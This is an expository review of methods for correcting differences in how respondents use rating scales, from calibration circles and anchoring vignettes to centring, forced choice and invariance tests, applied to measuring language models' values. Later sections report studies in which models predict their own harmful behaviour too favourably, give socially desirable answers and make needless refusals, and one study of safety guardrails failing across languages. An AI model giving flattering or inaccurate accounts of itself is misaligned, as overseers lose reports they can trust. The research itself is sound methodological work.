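Benjamin and colleagues see this as an unavoidable trade-off. Vignettes about life satisfaction could in principle correct for all the scale use that affects answers about life satisfaction, but respondents may perceive the vignettes differently. Ratings of circles avoid most of that problem, although eyesight and screens vary. However, they can't correct for scale use that is specific to life satisfaction. As a compromise, the researchers suggest looking for a family of topics across which people use the scale similarly and for which neutral questions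 exist.

Scale use also changes over time. When 2,472 people answered the 18 questions again, typically after seven weeks, 89% of the variance in stretchers was stable, but only 55% of the variance in shifters was. A shifter estimated from one survey is therefore a poor correction for a later one.

### Reviews, a revision and a pilot

Two wellbeing researchers, Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati, reviewed the study in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), published by The Unjournal, which commissions open evaluations of research. Both gave it 95 out of 100.

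Prati's main concern is that most surveys have room for two or three calibration questions at best, and he finds it unclear how well the correction would work with so few. Kaiser doubts that any question can meet both of the method's main requirements, since people are more likely to agree about a circle but more likely to use the scale the same way for a wellbeing vignette as for themselves. He also asked for a comparison with CHOPIT and for data from other countries and more traditional surveys. He thinks the most important result is that the correction changed the regression for life satisfaction so little, which he takes as tentative evidence that scale use is less of a problem than researchers had feared.

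Newer data make that less certain. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026) describes results from a revised version of the study, which its authors presented at a workshop in March 2026. The revised study asks three visual questions and three vignettes of about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel. The correction still didn't change whether unemployment and income have good or bad effects, but it changed the money value of a job by a factor of five.

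Economists calculate that value by dividing the coefficient for unemployment by the coefficient for income, and the correction had an especially large effect on the income coefficient. In the 2023 version, the same ratio for life satisfaction was 1.6 before the correction and between 1.3 and 1.8 afterwards, depending on the method. It is unclear why the two samples differ so much.

The Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, tried similar questions on 128 people in Britain, who rated the darkness of circles, the width of angles and how much of a square was full of triangles, from 0 to 10. Between 94% and 98% put the three versions of each item in the right order. In the American study, respondents ordered only 68% of the sets correctly, but half of those sets were vignettes, and a scale from 0 to 100 leaves more room for small reversals. The British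 sample was too small to estimate how scale use varies between groups. The square is also a doubtful choice, because respondents can estimate the percentage that is full and answer 5 when it looks like half.

### From circles to values

The darkness of a circle doesn't depend on anyone's morals, so neutral items like this avoid the circularity of correcting people's moral ratings with other moral judgements. Rosa, who gave the honest car seller only 6 out of 10, may avoid high numbers in general or have a demanding standard of honesty. Her ratings of circles can correct only for a tendency to avoid high numbers, leaving the effect of her moral standard in her answers, whereas a vignette about honesty would remove both.

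Neutral items therefore miss some differences that a researcher may want to keep, but they also miss differences that have nothing to do with morality. A harsh-sounding translation of "wrong", for example, will affect ratings of fare-dodging but not ratings of circles. Using the survey's own answer labels for the neutral items would catch some of these problems. If respondents rate their agreement with statements, the survey could include "This circle is dark", so that an oddly translated "strongly agree" affects the neutral items too.

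The harder condition is that general habits of scale use must carry over from perception to moral questions, which Benjamin and colleagues didn't test. Someone may choose the middle of the scale for abortion to avoid taking sides, but they have no such reason when rating how dark a circle is. Many value scales also run between two opposites, whereas a darkness scale runs from none to the maximum.

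A survey could test whether ratings of neutral objects reveal scale use by having the same people rate how dark circles are and how wrong unrelated acts are. People with stricter moral views have no obvious reason to see circles as darker, so a correlation between the two sets of ratings would suggest that people use the scale similarly for both. The comparison should be among people who are similar in other ways, since frequent churchgoers, for example, might give higher ratings in general and also have stricter views.

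If scale use does carry over, the American estimates indicate roughly how large the error would be. For something with an average rating of 54, people who attend services more than once a week would rate it about 4.5 points higher than similar people who never attend. That is about 0.4 points on a scale from 1 to 10, which is enough to create a small difference in values but not to explain a two-point gap.

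### A neutral item for a text model

All of this evidence comes from people. A researcher could show the same circles to a language model that accepts images, although the model might estimate the shade as a percentage and report that number. A model that reads only text needs a different item, because describing a circle as "70% black" would give the answer away.

A better item would state an exact quantity in a unit that doesn't suggest a point on the scale, such as "How heavy is a book that weighs 1,700 grams, compared with other books?" People and models could both answer it. This would remove the moral disagreement, but they might have different books in mind, so vignette equivalence could still fail.

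Respondents could also rate the text itself, such as how scrambled an alphabet is after two, six or twelve of its letters have been swapped. Everyone then sees the same object, but language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they may not perceive the disorder as people do. With either kind of item, the researcher should first check that the model puts the objects in the right order. If it rates a light book as heavier than a heavy one, a shifter and a stretcher can't describe the error.

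Models have a clear advantage as respondents because they can answer hundreds of calibration questions. This is useful because a model is a single respondent, so methods that work only for a whole sample don't help. If a model's errors were as large as a person's and independent between questions, going from 18 questions to 388 would reduce the standard error of its stretcher from 0.27 to about 0.06, which would make dividing by the stretcher much safer. The questions would have to be different, because repeating a question removes only random variation. In the American study, people's misjudgements of particular items were almost entirely stable over seven weeks, and a model may misjudge the same book every time.

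Even a precise estimate of scale use would be useless for correcting moral ratings if it applied only to neutral objects such as books and alphabets. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was less stable between questionnaires and choice tasks than within one questionnaire, which is a reason to doubt that the bias would carry over from the weight of books to the wrongness of euthanasia. Developers may also train a model to be cautious about contested moral questions, and this caution is unlikely to affect how it rates the weight of a book. If that training pulls the model's moral ratings towards the middle, the stretcher estimated from neutral items will be too large for the moral ones, and the correction will leave most of the compression in place.

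## What do centring, forced choice and invariance tests correct, and what do they lose?

Vignettes and calibration questions have to be in a questionnaire from the start, and most value surveys contain neither. Researchers who have only the ratings usually centre them. Those designing a new study can ask respondents to choose between options instead of rating them. Others test whether ratings are comparable before comparing them.

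### Centring

Researchers centre Schwartz value scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating of all the value items from that person's score on each value. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* calls this the recommended practice in value research and centres the models' answers before comparing the models' ranking of values with the human ranking.

In this invented example, Greta and Hugo rate from 1 to 6 how much four portraits resemble them. Greta's average is 3.5 and Hugo's is 4.5:

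| Value | Greta | Hugo | Centred score (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 6 | +1.5 |
| Security | 4 | 5 | +0.5 |
| Tradition | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |
| Power | 2 | 3 | −1.5 |

Suppose Hugo cares about each of the four values as much as Greta does but gives higher numbers. Centring then removes the error completely. Now suppose they use the scale in the same way, and Hugo cares more about all four values. He volunteers more than Greta does, checks the locks more often, keeps more of his grandparents' customs and campaigns harder for promotion. Their ratings are the same as in the first case, so centring removes a real difference.

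Each rating is the sum of three parts, apart from random error:

rating = shift in scale use + overall concern + priority of this value.

Centring subtracts both the shift in scale use and the overall level of concern for values, because the two can't be separated using the ratings alone. Baumgartner and Weijters advise against it for this reason, except where a questionnaire has reverse-keyed items. The usual defence of centring is that values matter most when they conflict, and that priorities then decide what people do. This justifies asking whether a model ranks benevolence further above security than Spaniards do, but not whether it cares more about tradition than they do.

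Centring can also create differences. If Hugo had given the same ratings as Greta except for a 5 on tradition, his average would be 4 and hers 3.5. His centred score would then be 1.5 points higher than hers on tradition and half a point lower on each of the other values, even though they rated those the same. This side effect shrinks as a questionnaire covers more values.

For language models, centring removes the constant shift that Meyer and colleagues found, even from questionnaires without reverse-keyed items. It doesn't correct compressed ratings, and a model that reads the scale backwards still gets an upside-down profile. Dividing the centred scores by each respondent's own standard deviation would undo compression, but it would also hide the difference between a respondent with strong priorities and one who is nearly indifferent.

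### Forced choice

In a forced-choice question, respondents choose which of two statements fits them better, or which of two actions they would take. There is no rating scale, so they can't favour high numbers or the midpoint. However, simple forced-choice scores, like centred ones, don't show how strongly a respondent holds the values overall. If a questionnaire pairs each of ten values with every other value once and counts how often each is chosen, every respondent's counts add up to 45. Someone who cares intensely about all ten values gets the same total as someone who cares about none. Psychologists call such scores ipsative, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) explains that they don't support valid comparisons between respondents.

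Statistical models of the choices don't automatically solve this. The Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess, gives each value a strength *θ* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(*θ*_B − *θ*_A)).

Adding the same number to every *θ* doesn't change the model's predictions, so the overall level is arbitrary. A researcher who posts on the Alignment Forum as Tim fitted this model to language models' answers to 43,960 chat questions, each of which set two values against each other. An automated grader scored how strongly each answer expressed either value. The resulting rankings correctly predicted which value would be expressed more strongly in 88.1% of new questions for Grok-4, but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

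The distances between strengths are also hard to compare across models. Grok-4 placed "dramatic craft" 7.10 units above "narrative restraint", which implies that dramatic craft would win about 99.9% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini placed it 1.73 units above, which implies about 85%. Grok-4 may have the stronger preference, or it may have a similar preference and answer more consistently. Estimating strengths this way also requires assuming that preferences are transitive and don't depend on context, and Tim doubts that this holds for language models.

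Okada and colleagues use Thurstonian item response theory, which can recover overall levels under some conditions. In this model, a statement's appeal is its loading multiplied by the respondent's level of the trait it measures, and the choice between two statements depends on the difference in their appeal. If both statements have equal positive loadings, the choice depends on *θ*₁ − *θ*₂, so raising both traits by the same amount has no effect. If one statement is reverse-keyed, the choice depends on *θ*₁ + *θ*₂, which reveals the overall level. Schwartz's portraits all describe people who hold a value, so pairing them would provide little information about overall levels.

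Forced choice reduced the effect of trying to look good in an experiment where nine models played 50 invented people with known personalities. The models answered either honestly or to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted the scores strongly in the desirable direction. When the same 60 statements appeared in 30 pairs matched for desirability, the shift was much smaller, and the scores still largely recovered the intended personalities. However, the models graded each comparison from 1 (left statement much more accurate) to 7 (right statement much more accurate), so a preference for the midpoint or the extremes could still affect the answers.

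### Position and label effects

Models often choose an option because of its position or letter. The standard remedy is to ask each question in both orders and average the answers. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that this can make a model that ignores the content look neutral. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas with no correct answer, 40 times each, and swapped the labels A and B in half of the runs. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time under both orders, so each option won exactly 50% of the time, the same result as for a model with no preference between them.

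DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter under both option orders on each of the 18 dilemmas. On an index from 0 (evenly split choices) to 1 (always the same choice), it scored 0.06. When Won and colleagues let it reason before answering, it favoured one letter on only 22% of the dilemmas and scored 0.63. They don't treat 0.63 as its true score, but the change shows that 0.06 did not measure neutrality. They recommend always reporting how often a model sticks to one letter. Disagreements in which two models clearly prefer opposite options are safer to trust, because a model that sticks to one letter picks each option about half the time and so shows no clear preference.

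The option letters may contribute more to the bias than the order of the options. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on knowledge questions in which removing the letters reduced GPT-3.5's measured bias from 5.5 to 1.0.

### Do ratings and choices agree?

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) put the same 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open-weight models in three ways. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in both orders, and wrote their own answers. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices to compare. In the median configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. All 17 did better than chance, though only ten met every statistical criterion set in advance. Option order affected the choices in all 18 configurations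 that qualified for that test.

A constant shift can't explain why a model chooses the response it rated lower, since the shift changes both ratings equally. Compressed ratings can reduce agreement between ratings and choices by producing ties. The rest of the disagreement may come from chance, order effects, or preferences that change when the alternatives appear side by side.

The implied ranking of Schwartz's ten values also changed with the format. Within a configuration, the median correlation was 0.73 between rankings from ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Conformity and benevolence ranked highest in the ratings, while self-direction and conformity ranked highest in the choices. The figures for free answers are tentative because the main scoring program found no values in almost half of those answers.

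A change of response format may affect associations less than rankings. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters who had to decide how to handle their feelings in 500 scenarios. In one format it picked one of three strategies, and in the other it rated all three from 1 to 5. Every statistically significant correlation between the characters' personalities and their strategies had the same direction in both formats.

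Forced-choice percentages depend on the questions. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models choices between two legitimate courses of action. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. So if a model chooses the traditional option 60% of the time, that percentage isn't a general measure of how traditional the model is.

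### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance means that items relate to the latent position in the same way in every group. The usual test assumes that

rating of an item = intercept + loading × latent position + random error.

The loading describes how strongly the rating responds to the latent position, and the intercept is the expected rating at a latent position of zero. Researchers test three increasingly strict levels:

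- *Configural* invariance requires the same structure, so that the same items measure the same values in each group.
- *Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, which allows comparisons of how strongly values relate to other things.
- *Scalar* invariance also requires equal intercepts, which allows comparisons of averages.

Suppose two items about tradition both have a loading of 1, and group B's average is higher than group A's by 0.5 points on one and 1.5 on the other. A difference in values would raise both averages equally, so at least one item must work differently in the two groups, and scalar invariance fails. If group B were 0.5 points higher on both items, the data would pass the test and researchers would attribute the gap to values. But a habit of giving ratings half a point higher would produce the same data.

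Baumgartner and Weijters warn that invariance tests often miss bias that is the same for every item. This is especially worrying for language models because the shift that Meyer and colleagues found would raise all of Schwartz's portrait ratings together, so a model could pass the test and still have inflated scores. Similarly, if everyone in a group stretches the scale equally, the test can fail to distinguish this from more varied views.

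### Alignment and approximate invariance

Exact scalar invariance is hard to achieve across many countries. The alignment method, which the statisticians Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014, estimates the group averages that keep the items as comparable as possible. It is designed to leave a few large item differences across groups rather than many moderate ones.

Suppose that group B's average is 0.5 points higher on three tradition items and 1.5 points higher on a fourth, and that all loadings are 1. The method adds up roughly the square roots of the differences that it doesn't attribute to values. If it attributes 0.5 points to values, only a difference of 1 on the fourth item remains, and the total is 1. If it attributes the average gap of 0.75 to values, three differences of 0.25 and one of 0.75 remain, and the total is about 2.4. The method chooses 0.5 because it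 gives the smaller total. This is correct if the fourth item is faulty, but not if a shared bias affected the other three.

Whether averages can be compared can depend on the method used to test invariance. In the cross-cultural study *El enfoque de alineamiento de máxima verosimilitud*, the standard test found 108 parameters that didn't fit, which ruled out comparing averages. The alignment method found an acceptable amount of non-invariance in the same data.

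Research on human values shows a similar pattern. Several studies of Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire found that scalar invariance failed across countries. *Testing for Approximate Measurement Invariance of Human Values* (2018) therefore applied a test that tolerates small differences to 274,447 respondents in 15 European countries. A newer questionnaire covers 19 narrower values. In data from eight countries, ten of the values reached exact scalar invariance and all 19 passed an approximate test. The approximate test may be more realistic, but like the exact test, it cannot detect a shift that affects every item.

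### Testing models against people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, compared loadings on a personality questionnaire. For the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", the loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. The squared loading is the share of variation in answers to the item that the trait explains, which was 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

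The 100 runs all come from one respondent, so low loadings are unsurprising even if the item works well for comparing different models. Sühr and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness in the comparison, and they report that instructing the model to play different people didn't produce invariance either.

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) avoided this problem by having models imitate particular people based on those people's answers to other questions. On one personality inventory, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five-trait structure regardless of how much information it received. But no comparison between models and people reached metric invariance, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings.

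Both studies concern personality rather than values. They also can't show whether one model answering for itself is comparable with a population. A loading describes how answers vary with the trait across respondents, so it can't be estimated from a single respondent. Testing many models together would provide the needed variation, but Sühr and colleagues caution that even different models may not be comparable with one another.

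### What to do after a failed test

A failed invariance test shows that the averages aren't comparable, but not how to correct them. The researcher can still compare using only the items that passed, which Baumgartner and Weijters consider acceptable if at least two items per concept remain. Schwartz's 21-portrait questionnaire has only two items for most values, so dropping either one would leave too few.

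Other corrections need more data. Zhang and Ma used part of their human sample to estimate the gap between the models' answers and people's on each item. Subtracting these gaps almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores but hardly improved the match between individuals' answers. Their models were supposed to copy people, so any gap was an error. When a model answers for itself, the same correction would remove the difference in values that the researcher wants to measure.

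The calibrated sigma method, which Baumgartner and Weijters describe, assigns new numbers to the answer categories according to how often each group uses them on a set of control statements. These statements are unrelated to the survey's subject and to one another. Suppose that on a five-point scale, 30% of group A's answers are below 3 and 30% are above it, while 35% of group B's answers are below 4 and 35% are above it. A 3 from group A and a 4 from group B are then both in the middle of their group's answers and get the same score. In Belgium, this removed an apparent difference between French and Dutch speakers in their need for predictability. The method requires the groups to have similar views on the control statements overall, and it does not correct for differences in scale use within each group.

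### Tying ratings to gambles

A researcher can also ask what respondents would risk to move from one point on the scale to another. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* did this with 300 people in Britain. They rated descriptions of five lives, from A (best) to E (worst), and the median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. They also chose between a guaranteed life and a gamble on a better or worse one. The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell in steps, to as little as one in a million, until they accepted the gamble.

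If someone is indifferent when the chance of the worse outcome is *p*, then

utility of the certain life = *p* × utility of the worse life + (1 − *p*) × utility of the better life.

For example, someone who is indifferent between life C and a gamble with a 10% chance of D and a 90% chance of B places C nine-tenths of the way from D to B, but the median ratings place it halfway.

In gambles about their own lives, the median participant treated a step down as 2.2 times as important as the next step up. For someone who did this in every gamble between adjacent lives, moving from E to D would be worth more than ten times (2.2³) as much as moving from B to A, although the median ratings rise by two points in both cases.

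These distances depend on a respondent's attitude to risk, though not on how they use numbers. People tend to overweight small probabilities. In one of the study's calculations, the median participant's choices on behalf of society implied that a life satisfaction of 5.69 for everyone would be as good as Britain's current distribution, which averages 7.45, a gap of 1.76 points. When the study adjusted for typical overweighting, the largest gap fell to 0.74.

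Gambles don't measure how much a respondent cares overall either. The study set death to 0 and the best life to 1 for every participant, so someone who cares intensely about everything gets the same end points as someone who is nearly indifferent. Gambles about values would have the same limitation.

### Answering in words

Respondents can also answer in their own words, and another person or a model can convert the answers into ratings. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) tested this on survey answers written by Claude Haiku 4.5. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, compared each answer with five anchor statements, one for each point on the scale. The rating was an average of the five points, weighted by how similar each point's anchor was to the answer.

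On 69 test answers, the embedding method gave the expected rating 65–67% of the time and came within one point 91% of the time. Claude got 87% correct when it rated the texts directly. Vera Pichardo therefore recommends the embedding method for its independence from the model that wrote the answers rather than for its accuracy. In another experiment, the errors in Claude's direct ratings had about a quarter of the variance of the embedding method's errors. Vera Pichardo interprets the smaller variance as compression, but a more accurate rater would also make smaller errors.

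Mapping every answer in the same way gives all respondents the same thresholds. But respondents who use rating scales differently may also word their answers differently. When LaMDA called family "super important", it may have cared more than a model that writes "important", or it may have had a more enthusiastic style. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons between models. On Schwartz's portraits, its ten models' own ratings had an average correlation of 0.874 with the scores that GPT-4o gave their answers. The ratings could still be much higher or lower than GPT-4o's scores overall, because adding a point to every rating doesn't change the correlation.

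The judge's own scale use can also cause error. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that different models rated the same texts very differently on how strongly they expressed a value, and sometimes disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed it. When the judges ranked texts against one another instead, the results were much more stable and agreed better with human labels. Ranking makes the scores more consistent but doesn't correct for an enthusiastic writer.

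### The methods compared

| Method | What it assumes | What it can recover | What it destroys or misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Everyone cares equally about values overall | Priorities, despite a constant shift | Destroys differences in overall concern |
| Forced choice | Position and labels don't decide the answer | Priorities, without a rating scale | Usually destroys differences in overall concern |
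| Invariance tests | Bias differs between items | Which items work differently | Misses bias shared by all items; corrects nothing |
| Alignment | Most items are comparable | Group averages, despite a few faulty items | Counts bias shared by most items as a difference in values |
| Calibrated sigma | Groups have similar views on the control statements | Group averages, despite uneven use of categories | Misses differences in scale use within groups |
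| Gambles | Choices reflect the outcomes, not attitudes to risk | Relative distances between outcomes | Destroys differences in overall concern |
| Mapping free text | The same words express the same strength of feeling | Levels, without the respondent's own thresholds | Misses differences in style |
| Reverse-keyed items | Both kinds of item measure the same trait, and scale use is a constant shift | Levels, despite that shift | Misses compression and backwards reading |
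| Calibration questions | Scale use carries over from neutral objects | Levels, despite general shifting and stretching | Misses scale use specific to the topic |
| Anchoring vignettes | Response consistency and vignette equivalence | Levels, even if thresholds are uneven | Destroys moral standards that act as thresholds |

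## Would the assumptions hold for language models, and how could one find out?

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses anchoring vignettes to correct the value ratings of language models. The closest work uses only part of the method. Vera Pichardo's anchor statements, for instance, define points on the scale instead of describing someone for the model to rate. The evidence on response consistency and vignette equivalence in models therefore comes from experiments designed for other purposes, and it gives reasons to doubt both assumptions.

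### Rating oneself and rating others

Response consistency requires a model to use the same thresholds for itself and for the characters. A model may not do this, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced one such self-description, the denial of consciousness, through the published training stages of two families of small open models. The usual denial was rare in the vast text collections used in the first training phase but common in the small sets of example dialogues that developers chose for later phases. Most of the trained self-description disappeared when the prompt left out the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is.

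If training also supplies set phrases about values, a model's self-rating may come from those phrases, but there are no such phrases about Vera, Tomas and Irene, the fictional car sellers. A model that has learned to say it has no personal values might rate honesty's importance to itself at 1 and still give Irene a 9. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and consciousness is not a value, so the study shows only how such a gap could arise. Some training effects also change how models describe others. Šekrst cites work by Kim and colleagues in which safety training made models less inclined to attribute minds to animals and natural objects as well as to themselves. The vignettes remove any effect that changes self-ratings and ratings of characters equally.

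*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) directly compared models' first-person and third-person predictions. It measured how 12 model versions behaved in nine tests, for example how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Each model then predicted its own rates and, separately, those of "capable AI agents in general". On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Their self-predictions were also lower than the measured rates of harmful behaviour, so the predictions were biased in the models' own favour rather than accurate reports of better-than-average behaviour.

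A percentage has no vague categories, so this result is not itself a difference in thresholds. But a model that describes itself too favorably in percentages may well do so on a rating scale too. Vignettes can't correct for that bias, just as they can't correct for people who overstate their own health problems but not other people's.

A similar gap appears when models simulate survey respondents. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that rewording questions in the third person reduced socially desirable answering on most of the questions where this was the only change. The model may have responded less as if it were being evaluated, become less likely to agree with the user, or switched from playing a person to predicting how a population would answer. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, first-person and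 third-person answers differ for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### Do models rate fictional people freely?

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) found that training affects more than what models write about themselves, which makes vignettes less useful. The study used another kind of vignette from social science, a description of a person whose sex, religion, occupation and other features vary at random. Such descriptions can bring out prejudices that people would deny if asked directly. Eleven open-weight models and about 500 people per task rated the same descriptions.

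In one task, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans. Four of the six instruction-trained models rated trans women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher, and the other two rated the groups almost equally. Yet the same models often chose stereotyped answers in a separate question-answering test. Weeber and colleagues conclude that words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable answers that the models learned in training.

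They didn't test this mechanism directly, and one result fits it poorly. The base version of Mistral favoured trans women by 0.17 points even though it had no instruction training. Whatever the cause, a vignette for models should leave out words for social groups, because such a word could raise one character's rating without affecting the others or the self-rating.

### Do self-ratings match behaviour?

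Correcting for scale use can't add information that a self-rating never contained. In the experiments of Blandfort and Pawar, models' predictions of their own behaviour hardly correlated with their actual behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But their answers to the same questions about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28), and the average of other models' self-predictions did better (0.35). A model's description of itself therefore seems to be mostly a description of AI assistants, made somewhat too favourable. Recent large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed no detectable improvement in self-reports, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small one.

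Questionnaires written for humans might ask models about the wrong things. To rule this out, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about behaviour typical of language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers. The 25 models' self-ratings formed five consistent traits, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for caution, the trait on which human raters were most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rated itself as far less cautious than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more cautious than average.

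The closest evidence on values comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), in which ten models and 47 Americans completed a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and then chose between actions in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. The correlation between a respondent's ten value scores and the values expressed in their choices averaged 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people, so the gap between reported values and choices isn't unique to models.

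Vignettes could do little to raise these correlations, because a linear correction shifts and stretches all ten scores alike, which leaves a correlation unchanged. Most of the mismatch must therefore come from something other than the shifter and stretcher. The questionnaire and the dilemmas may measure different things, or the respondent may have no stable priorities to measure.

### Reading the same vignette differently

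Vignette equivalence could fail for models because of language, wording or training. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models assess political figures in several languages. The assessments were more positive on average in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages, and least positive in Russian. As with human vignette ratings, the model may use the answer labels differently in Arabic or associate different information with the same person.

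Comparing several models doesn't solve this. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) corrects models that grade text in different languages by removing whatever is peculiar to one combination of model and language:

peculiarity = model's average in the language − model's overall average − language's average + grand average.

If every model graded Swahili 5 points too low, the error would affect the first and third terms equally and cancel out, so the correction would not remove it. Detecting it would require an outside standard, such as human ratings.

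Differences in understanding can also look like differences in scale use. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models rated the quality of answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers used known correct and incorrect answers to mark the two ends of the scale. Correct answers received 3.91 on average and incorrect ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When the models also saw the right answer, the gap grew to 3.30. A researcher with only the first result might have concluded that the models compress their ratings, even though the models often couldn't tell which answers were right.

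The same mistake would distort a correction based on vignettes. If a model fails to grasp how much Irene gave up, its ratings of Vera and Irene will be too close. The linear formula divides by the gap between those ratings, so halving the gap doubles the corrected distance between the self-rating and Vera's rating.

Models may at least put the characters in the right order. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model and human ratings of what a person's way of speaking suggests about them. The rank correlations were high, from 0.83 to 0.95, but the models got the size of the differences wrong. A correct order is therefore much weaker evidence of equivalence than it may seem.

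### Safety prompts in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied DIF methods to a related problem. They gave 315 mostly harmful requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, which were 16 models at up to four settings of randomness. With ten attempts per request, this produced 1.9 million answers, and GPT-5.2 graded each one for safety. The statistical model is

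probability of a safe answer = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)]).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, θⱼ is the general safety of configuration *j* and δⱼₗ is the adjustment for language *l*. In the second, βᵢ is how hard request *i* is to answer safely in English, γₗ is the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τᵢₗ, the DIF, is the extra difficulty specific to this request in this language. The multiplier αᵢ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

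Adding 1 to every τ in a language and subtracting 1 from γ changes none of the predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore needed anchors, requests that work nearly the same way in every language. They first dropped requests that almost always or almost never received safe answers. For each remaining request, they then calculated a standard DIF statistic between English and each other language, and they chose the 40 requests with the lowest averages as anchors.

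Anchors leave another ambiguity in the equation. Adding the same number to γ and to every configuration's δ in a language also leaves the result unchanged, so the answers alone can't show whether all the models are less safe in Swahili or all the requests are harder to answer safely in it.

One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Among 30 well-translated requests with extreme DIF, native speakers found cultural or conceptual differences in 12, such as references to the FBI. A vignette about honesty could have the same problem even if it is translated correctly. English had the highest failure rate in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from the Grok family.

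Like anchoring vignettes, these anchors serve as a common reference point, because all respondents receive them and the researcher assumes that they sit at the same level for everyone. But the models answer the requests instead of rating them, and a single outside judge grades the answers. The anchors therefore correct for differences between requests, not for a respondent's thresholds, and the assumption of response consistency doesn't apply. Researchers also usually fix the intended levels of vignettes in advance, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose their anchors because they looked stable in the data.

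Choosing anchors this way is circular, so they tested it on simulated data in which they had planted DIF. The table shows the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had DIF, averaged over 300 simulations per cell. "Harder" means harder to answer safely.

| Requests with planted DIF | Anchors chosen at random | Half harder, half easier | 59% harder, 41% easier | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
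| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

The method works very well when DIF runs in both directions. When half the requests have DIF, all in the same direction, the method does worse than choosing at random, because the affected requests can be mistaken for the norm. The 59/41 split matches the estimates from the real data. Those estimates depend on the chosen anchors, so that column checks consistency rather than providing independent proof, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

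One-sided DIF is a realistic worry for value vignettes. Models learn from similar texts and often receive similar training, so they could all see more honesty in half the characters than people do. A researcher who kept only the vignettes that appeared free of DIF might then keep the half that models and people see differently.

### A study of one value

A study of both assumptions could start with honesty, using descriptions of six fictional car sellers. The least honest would keep quiet even though telling the truth would cost nothing, and the most honest would give up a year's wages to tell it. As before, the descriptions should differ only in what honesty would cost the seller and what the seller decides, and the names shouldn't hint at a social group.

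A language model earns no wages, so it may be unclear what it means for the model to value honesty as much as Irene does. A second set of characters could be AI assistants. One might admit that it had skipped part of a task, even though the user would then switch to a competitor. This would make the comparison with humans harder, because people would be rating machines and then themselves. If a model used clearly different thresholds for human sellers and AI assistants with similar conduct, it would be hard to anchor the model's self-rating with either set.

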